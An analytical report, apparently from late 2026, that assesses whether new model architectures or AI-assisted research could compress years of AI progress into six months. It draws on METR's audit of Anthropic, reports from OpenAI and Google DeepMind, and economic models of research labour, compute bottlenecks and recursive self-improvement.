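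Merrill and colleagues then trained smaller models to find out whether the gain grows with scale. The exponents for the two designs were statistically indistinguishable. The clearest difference was in the constant that multiplies the data term of the scaling law, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with both exponents set to 0.22. Since

(94.9 ÷ 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8,

a transformer would need about 1.8 times as much text to shrink that term equally. The full curves project savings of 1.3-fold for a model of 1 billion parameters and 1.9-fold for one of 70 billion. Even the larger figure is worth only three months.

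There is some theoretical reason to expect new abilities from hybrids. Merrill and colleagues proved that hybrids can represent certain problems in evaluating code that neither attention nor recurrent layers can represent alone. But the hybrid showed no sudden improvement in programming. It was slightly worse than the transformer at code after pretraining and slightly better after a further stage of training. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) also proves that, on a task that chains functions one after another, even exponentially more linear-attention layers add little to what a few full-attention layers can do.

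In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a hybrid model near the frontier, though it then trailed the best closed models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and three of every four attention layers use a fixed-size memory. Kimi (2026) reports about 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of the previous generation, Kimi K2, described a year earlier (Kimi Team, 2025). That figure includes gains from better data and training methods, and from a new way for layers to read the output of much earlier layers. Methods ordinarily improve threefold in a year, so one of the most ambitious redesigns of 2026 roughly matched the existing trend.

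### Diffusion language models

Most language models generate one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a block of masked tokens and fills in several at once, which makes better use of chips that would otherwise wait for data from memory. Open models of this kind generate text about 2.5 times as fast at similar accuracy, and companies report that their commercial models are up to ten times as fast.

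Diffusion language models take more compute to train than ordinary autoregressive ones. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models with up to 2.1 billion parameters. By the usual scoring method, a diffusion model that works on the whole text at once needed 17.8 times the compute of an ordinary model to reach the same loss. More accurate scoring lowered this to 12.8 times. Having the model work in blocks of 32 tokens, with a more efficient network, lowered it to 7.8, and shrinking the blocks to four tokens lowered it to 3.0.

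Greater scale would not close the gap soon. The whole-text diffusion model had a scaling exponent of 0.0659, compared with 0.0618 for the ordinary model. If that small difference is real and both curves continue, they would meet at about 10³⁷ FLOP, ten billion times the compute of today's largest runs. However, *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) suggests that a different type of diffusion, which uses uniform noise, could eventually scale better than ordinary training.

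The speed still has value, because a developer could use a tenfold faster model to do ten times as much work per task. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, where extra computation helps more than usual, that would be worth about eight months of progress. But a three- to eightfold increase in training cost is equivalent to losing five to ten months, so the net effect is probably small.

### Looping and reasoning in hidden states

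A looped transformer passes its internal results through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more computation without having to send every intermediate result through text. The idea dates from 2019. The largest examples reported in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) have 20 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active for each token.

Looping saves memory more than computation. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, found that a looped model matched an ordinary model about twice its size on reasoning tests when both were trained with the same compute. The smaller model is easier to fit on scarce chips, but matching at equal compute means a multiplier of 1, or no gain in compute efficiency. *Loop the Loopies!* notes that ordinary scaling can even beat looping at equal compute, and offers a training recipe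 intended to prevent this.

The greater hope is that a looped model could loop more on a hard problem. So far this has worked only up to a point. In *Parcae* (2026), the benefit of running extra loops after training levelled off predictably at every model size. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls the scaling of current looped models unreliable and looks for the cause in how their internal states change from loop to loop.

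The Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025 attracted attention because it did well on the ARC-AGI puzzles with only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples. It has two recurrent parts, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the model's features and found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well as the two-part design. Much of the performance came from refining the answer repeatedly and from training on many altered versions of the puzzles. A result this narrow can't be used to estimate a compute multiplier for general models.

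Start-ups are also promoting new architectures. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Zuzanna Stamirowska, the chief executive of Pathway, describes the company's work on models that reason in hidden states and learn from experience. Pathway stands to gain from a change of architecture, and its models, like any others, need to be compared with a well-tuned transformer at several scales.

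### Continual learning and world models

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so its work doesn't change the model, though it can read notes about that work later. Nested Learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, treats a network as a set of learning problems inside one another. Some parts of the network change quickly as the model reads, while others change slowly and preserve older knowledge. The researchers tested the idea in Hope, a model with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

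Continual learning could make a large difference to month-long projects, in which a person gets better as the work goes on, if it worked at full size. Loss on a fixed set of text might barely change, so effective compute would be the wrong measure of the improvement. A fair test would compare a model that learns continually with an ordinary one that has a long input window, written notes and frequent retraining. Developers already use these substitutes, so any leap would be limited to what the substitutes cannot do.

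Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to move further from language models, to a world model that learns, mostly from video, to predict an abstract description of what will happen next. It would plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model from this line of research, has about 1.2 billion parameters.

The start-up Accelerated Understanding has built a newer non-transformer system, also for the physical world. According to 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), the company says its model can take in 5 trillion units of data at once, about 5 million times as much as leading language models. But those units describe physical quantities such as temperature, and the company did not build the model mainly to understand or write text. Such systems could transform robotics or chip design without changing the time horizons and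 capability indices used to measure progress in this report.

### From first paper to leading model

Even successful designs have usually taken years to reach the leading models, although the transformer needed only about one.

| Change | First paper | First known use at or near the frontier | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, 2018 | 1 year |
| Mixture of experts in language models | 2017 | GPT-4 (reportedly), 2023 | 6 years |
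| Linear attention | 2020 | MiniMax M1 and Kimi K3, 2025–26 | 5 to 6 years |
| Looped transformer | 2019 | None known | At least 7 years |

Part of the delay comes from engineering. A mixture of experts works badly if some experts get most of the tokens and others get few or none, and the problem grows with the number of experts. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token. Its developers had to devise a new method of balancing the load and, as *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains, a way to stop intermediate values from growing out of control. New designs also need fast kernels, the low-level programs that run each operation on a chip.

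The delay before a new architecture reaches large models may be getting shorter. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) says that developers mostly scaled up models and data from 2022 to 2024, and that large developers then began to accept bigger changes in architecture. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot tried K3's form of linear attention in an experimental model, Kimi Linear, in 2025. K3 followed on 16 July 2026, at least six and a half months later. That is very quick, but still longer than the six-month window, and Moonshot already had a working design at the start.

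AI can shorten the engineering further. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation. Such help makes a design usable sooner, but inventing a better design is a different task.

### The case for a surprise

Published research may be a poor guide to the architectures companies have. A developer that found a much better one would have good reason to keep it secret, and could have spent 2026 testing it at increasingly large scales. The first public sign of it might be a finished model. Some experienced people think better architectures remain to be found. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports that Jerry Tworek, once one of OpenAI's firmest believers in reinforcement learning, has concluded that it did not lead to AGI. He has left OpenAI to work on new architectures with a former Google model lead.

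Larger runs could also reveal good designs that nobody could have recognised in smaller ones. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes a new set of possible improvements available, because methods that improve faster with compute become easier to distinguish from a well-tuned rival. If so, modest results in small experiments are weak evidence about what works at 10²⁷ FLOP.

Secrecy could remove the delay between paper and product, but the gain would still have to be enormous, and it would be hard to miss during testing. If a new design improved on the transformer's scaling slope as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM's, and broke even with the transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP, its advantage would already be 36-fold at 10²² FLOP. Its developer would probably use it in smaller products well before the largest run, so part of the gain would arrive early. A sudden increase in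 scale would not change this much, because a run with eight times the compute would multiply the design's advantage by only 8^0.39, or about 2.2.

Another possible shortcut is to change a finished model instead of pretraining a new one. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) converts trained transformers into hybrids by replacing some of their attention layers and then training the models further. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) cites a 2025 method for adding loops to a pretrained model. A developer could do this kind of conversion well within six months.

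Converting a model to a hybrid mainly makes it more efficient to run. The further training is meant to recover quality lost in the change, and *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) warns that performance may fall if the conversion replaces critical layers. Adding loops could improve reasoning, but the levelling-off reported in *Parcae* gives little reason to expect a gain of several hundredfold. A design that learns better from data would help most during pretraining, but a converted model has already been pretrained with the old design.

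The field has had one architectural change of the required size in the 28 half-years since 2012, which suggests a base rate of roughly 4 per cent per half-year. The chance could be higher now because more researchers work on the problem and AI helps them. But the transformer took years and much larger computers to reach its full advantage, and this leap would have to be complete by June.

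## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Apart from the transformer, no single discovery on record was large enough to provide most of three years' progress at once. But AI could help researchers find many smaller improvements much faster. Figures published in autumn 2026 on how far this has already happened at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind range from a doubling of the pace of progress to no significant change.

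### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough figures come from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

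The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about 11 months of progress at the earlier pace in six months.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the statistical interval, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

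Including unreleased models made an important difference to the result. Based on public scores alone, Claude Mythos Preview could still be a one-off jump followed by progress at the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the latest internal models, which continue the steeper trend.

Part of the gain could still be a one-time jump. The forum writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI redraw METR's chart in several ways. One version, with a sudden rise at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit the data quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised the factor to 1.69. At that rate, six months would bring about ten months of progress at the old pace.

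### Did Anthropic speed up or catch up?

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the scores understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than AI assistance, might explain the whole change. nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the public index doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a new acceleration on top of the one in 2024, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as they originally did. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its speed once. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later.

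This would explain why the factor is smaller for the industry as a whole. It is less clear why the change would have come so late, since Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025. Anthropic may have taken longer to scale up the method than to introduce it.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though it accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff have no consensus on AI's share.

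### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

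To choose between the explanations, an outsider would most need estimates of algorithmic progress. If Anthropic's methods had improved about three times as fast as usual, the doubling would be easier to believe than it is from benchmark scores alone. Knowing which methods improved would also help show whether AI assistance or a late adoption of reinforcement learning was responsible. METR has seen this evidence and still favours AI as the main cause. Its view deserves some weight, although it found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

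An earlier disclosure shows that what a company leaves out can matter a lot. In a public report in August, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

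The difference between "less than two" and "about two" matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when overall progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

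METR also disclosed some limits on its independence. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

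### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work. Researchers mainly improve methods, but much of the growth in effective compute comes from adding chips. Improving methods also requires experiments, which themselves need chips.

Suppose that better methods, or software, normally supply a share s of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. If software progress becomes r times as fast and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, overall progress becomes

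m = (1 − s) + s × r

times as fast. Rearranging this gives the software speed-up needed for a chosen overall factor:

r = 1 + (m − 1)/s.

With computing power growing fourfold a year and software improving threefold, software's share of overall progress, s, is ln 3 ÷ ln 12, or 0.44. To double the overall rate of progress, software has to improve about 3.3 times as fast (1 + 1/0.44).

The remaining step goes from software to labour. A common simplification, known as a Cobb–Douglas function, treats labour and compute for experiments as equally important:

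rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute keeps growing as usual, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up. Doubling overall progress requires a software speed-up of 3.3, so labour has to rise by a factor of 3.3², or about 11. The table applies the same calculation to METR's estimates and to a three-year leap.

| Overall factor | What it represents | Earlier progress made in six months | Software speed-up | Labour uplift |
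|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 7 months | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 | All developers | 8 months | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis | 11 months | 3.0 | 9 |
| 2.8 | Top of METR's 95 per cent interval | 17 months | 5.1 | 26 |
| 6 | Three years in six months | 36 months | 12.3 | 150 |

Because of the squaring, modest differences in estimated progress imply large differences in labour uplift. Progress factors of 1.4 and 1.9 differ by about a third, but the corresponding labour uplifts are 3.6 and 9.

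The table also attributes all of the acceleration to extra labour from AI. If overall progress has doubled but AI accounts for only 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone speeds progress up by a factor of 1.8, which requires an uplift of about 8.

The weights in the formula are guesses. Doubling progress would take an uplift of 7 if labour had an exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5, and 19 if the exponent were 0.4. The share s is also uncertain. If methods normally improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, s rises to 0.62 and the required uplift falls to about 7.

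In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) made a similar calculation, but had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence. If software normally supplies between half and two thirds of growth, a doubling requires a software speed-up of about 2.5 to 3. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes. Squaring the wider range gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

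Cotra then raised the estimate to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find. In the past, companies offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips. When research suddenly speeds up, it uses up the easier ideas faster, while the number of people still grows at roughly the old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep increasing to hold progress at its new pace. By the same argument, the 11-fold figure above is what a doubling needs at the start, and sustaining it for months would take more.

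Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is also different from having ten times as many researchers, because ten people usually can't do a series of dependent steps in a tenth of the time, and they have to spend some time coordinating.

### The fourfold and twelvefold claims

Anthropic's staff have reported an uplift close to what Cotra's calculation requires. In October they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. By the formula, this would make overall progress about 2.1 times as fast. Cotra found the agreement surprisingly good.

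The match between the reported figure and the calculation is weaker support than it seems. The figure comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The calculation could also have matched any reported figure from 7-fold to 19-fold, depending on the exponent chosen between 0.4 and 0.6.

A similar dispute began in the spring, when Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive. Anthropic wrote that it took the number seriously and that it matched internal experience. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the most straightforward reading is that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI at all if its technical staff could instead work four hours in every hour, without tiring, at everything from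 meetings to writing code. Redwood Research considered this a very strong claim and thought an uplift that large very unlikely, but its forecasts would have changed radically if it had believed the claim.

The formula separates two questions in this dispute: how large the uplift was and how much progress it would yield. A true fourfold uplift would double the speed of software progress, which would make overall progress 1.44 times as fast. Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling, expected less than that for 2026. According to Mowshowitz, he expected overall progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.8 to 2.8.

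Counting code avoids relying on employees' impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this figure, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that coding and other work combine in a Cobb–Douglas function. METR (2026) published the calculation in July, along with other standard models, all of which put the uplift above 2. Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree.

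The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as valuable as before. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it for things that weren't worth the effort before, such as a chart that somebody looks at once. Even taken at face value, an uplift of 2.8 would speed up overall progress only by a factor of 1.3. The increase in code therefore falls well short of explaining a doubling, unless AI also helped substantially with other work or the uplift grew a lot between the spring and October.

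### Why people misjudge their own speed

METR has run experiments comparing work with and without AI. In one from early 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (interval 2 to 39 per cent), and the developers overestimated how much it helped them.

A follow-up began that August with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original study, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI and new developers 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals include zero.

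By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which undermined the experiment. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them unaided. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to record how long a task had taken. METR concluded that its results probably understate the benefit, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

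Both experiments and self-reports can misstate the speed-up from AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours, and AI saves 10 per cent of the time on seven of them and 90 per cent on the other three. All ten now take 13.2 hours instead of 20, a speed-up of 1.5. If the developer withholds the three best tasks from an experiment, the experiment will show a speed-up of only 1.1. If the developer instead reports the average of the speed-ups on individual tasks, the three tenfold gains raise the figure to 3.8. These two estimates differ by more than a factor of three, even with honest reporting and accurate timing.

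Asking only about speed can also miss how valuable the work is to a company. An agent may take ten minutes to build a tool that would have taken a developer a week, but this doesn't save a week if nobody would have built the tool otherwise. A survey that METR (2026) described in May therefore asks separately about speed and the value of people's work. METR considers such surveys flawed but useful, and thinks the worst problem is that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

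Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic used one in its February risk report to support the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR further objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

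### OpenAI's measurements

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents were doing three days' work for every day worked by a human researcher.

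If all that work were as valuable as the researchers' own, the total would be four times what people did alone, and the formula would give an overall factor of about 1.4. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers give agents some work they would not have bothered to do themselves. OpenAI also expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of research activity, since research has many possible bottlenecks.

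The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46 per cent of the tasks researchers delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours. This implies a 50 per cent time horizon of a little under three hours on actual research work, about a tenth of the 27 hours METR measured on tasks with checkable answers. Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they think an agent can manage, so the horizon on all their work may be shorter.

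The time saved at this success rate is modest. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes describing a three-hour task and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand in the 54% of cases where the agent fails. The average time is then 0.33 + 0.54 × 3, or just under two hours, a speed-up of about 1.5. Researchers can gain more by running several agents at once or by using partly finished work.

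Agents' abilities also vary between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. In research that needs both, the slower part limits the overall speed. If agents made half of a project ten times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would be only 1.8 times as fast.

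The heaviest users at OpenAI run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. This shows researchers find the agents useful, but the money is an input to research, not a measure of its output. It also pays for chips that could otherwise run experiments, which the formula treats as equally important.

In the November report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI counts research experiments and lines of code as outputs, alongside its own version of the ECI. Only the ECI version measures whether the resulting models are better. With a fixed number of chips, a researcher who runs twice as many experiments must halve their average size, and results from small experiments may not hold at full scale.

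### Google DeepMind's finding

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind looked for an acceleration in October and found no significant one. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

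This is good evidence against a doubling in the pace of progress at Google, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable labour uplift. If AI had made Google's researchers twice as productive, the formula would predict overall progress only 1.18 times as fast. On an index that normally rises by 15.5 points a year, that would add less than three points a year. The uncertainty in a single model's score can be that large, as it was for Mythos Preview, so Google could easily miss the change.

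At the end of November, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have become more useful to Google within those weeks, or he may have used the term for any help that AI gives to its developers. The remark included no number, so it is weaker evidence than a steady index, though the index may not yet reflect Google's newest models.

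## Judging whether the speed-up can compound within six months

If Anthropic's pace has doubled, as METR estimates, the company will make about a year of ordinary progress in the next six months. It would make three years of progress in that time only if the speed-up grew, with each better model making research faster and the next model arriving sooner.

### How the loop works

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a more capable model. The question is whether this loop can keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips.

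The number r summarizes the last stage. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort counts all the research done so far, so each doubling takes more work than the last.

Suppose AI does all the research, labour is the only input and hardware is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. The next doubling requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the work now goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

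2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes two months, the next three take:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 1 | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 1.4 months | 1 month | 0.7 months |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, and fades when r is below 1. With an r of 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than seven months. That is impossible, so software would have to approach some limit before then.

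### Published estimates of r

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which found that r could be above 1, though the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concluded that the loop is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The later Forethought forecast by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2.

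The futurist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has an r of 1, his estimate implies that r is now between 0.1 and 0.2.

### What the two main forecasts assume

Davidson and Houlden measure time from the point when AI has fully automated AI research. Their result depends on how much faster software progress becomes at that point, on r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They give a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress within a year. The chance of that much progress within six months must be lower, and full automation would have to come first. If there were a 10 per cent chance of full automation at the very start of the six months, the chance of more than three years of progress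 by this route would be less than 6 per cent.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, instead forecasts when that automation will arrive. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

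| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste, the judgement of which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
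| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The full model's median date, in February, is the only one before June. It deserves attention because no other method in the table fully includes the feedback from automation to the speed of progress. But in August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November, so the February date comes from a small and unusual set of runs. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

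AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts substantially before. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier models had, largely because the group assumed AI would help less before then. METR's findings contradict that assumption most directly.

Lifland and colleagues published their update quickly and say it may contain modelling errors, but they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They could not work out why the August model had been so wrong. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

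In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move such dates a lot. Davidson is also less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

### Whether research can outrun its experiments

The main objection to the loop is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. A million extra AI researchers might achieve little if they all have to wait for the same chips.

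Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, for example through smaller and better chosen experiments. If it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back the whole process. The labour formula used earlier, in which software progress depends on the square root of labour times compute, has a σ of exactly 1.

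When σ is below 1, there is a limit to what labour can do alone. If labour and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour can speed up research by no more than

2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| σ | Largest possible speed-up of software research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.7 | 5-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Three years of progress in six months requires software to improve about 12 times as fast as usual, which is impossible if σ is below about 0.78. Even at 0.8, the required labour uplift is nearly 50,000, compared with 150 when σ is 1.

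In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compared the companies' research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily substitute for each other.

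They then allowed for the growing size of the leading models. Experiments close to that size have become more expensive, even though each operation has become cheaper. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

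The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They note that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Their employee counts also include staff who do no research.

Evidence from other industries suggests there would be some bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that labour and capital often complement each other elsewhere in the economy, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 in American manufacturing. Epoch AI also conceded that it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

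Davidson's latest reply is that progress at Anthropic sped up even though training compute grew no faster than before. This counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, in which extra labour barely helps. If labour alone caused the doubling, the formula above implies that software research sped up 3.3-fold and that σ is at least 0.63.

A bottleneck could still prevent a three-year leap. Davidson finds it plausible that compute will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and a σ between 0.63 and 0.78 would allow the doubling but not the leap. Some of the best new methods may also work only at scales that require more chips. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months but was not confident.

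### Training time and the work left to people

The speed-up can compound only as fast as researchers receive better models. Suppose a new model arrives every three months and the pace stays constant in between. If progress runs at twice the ordinary rate for the first three months, it has to run at ten times the ordinary rate for the next three to average six times over the whole period. With a new model every month and the same starting pace, the pace would have to rise by 44 per cent each time and end at about 12 times the ordinary rate.

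Monthly improvements are realistic from further training of an existing model, but not from large pretraining runs. In its paper on automated research, Forethought names training time and limited compute for experiments as the two major obstacles. It expects both to slow progress but considers workarounds plausible.

Tasks that AI still does badly could also hold back the loop. The slowest part of research limits the overall speed, so an uplift of 150 would be possible only if people were left with less than 1 per cent of the original work. A few slow tasks, such as deciding which results to believe, could therefore affect the overall speed more than all the tasks AI already does well.

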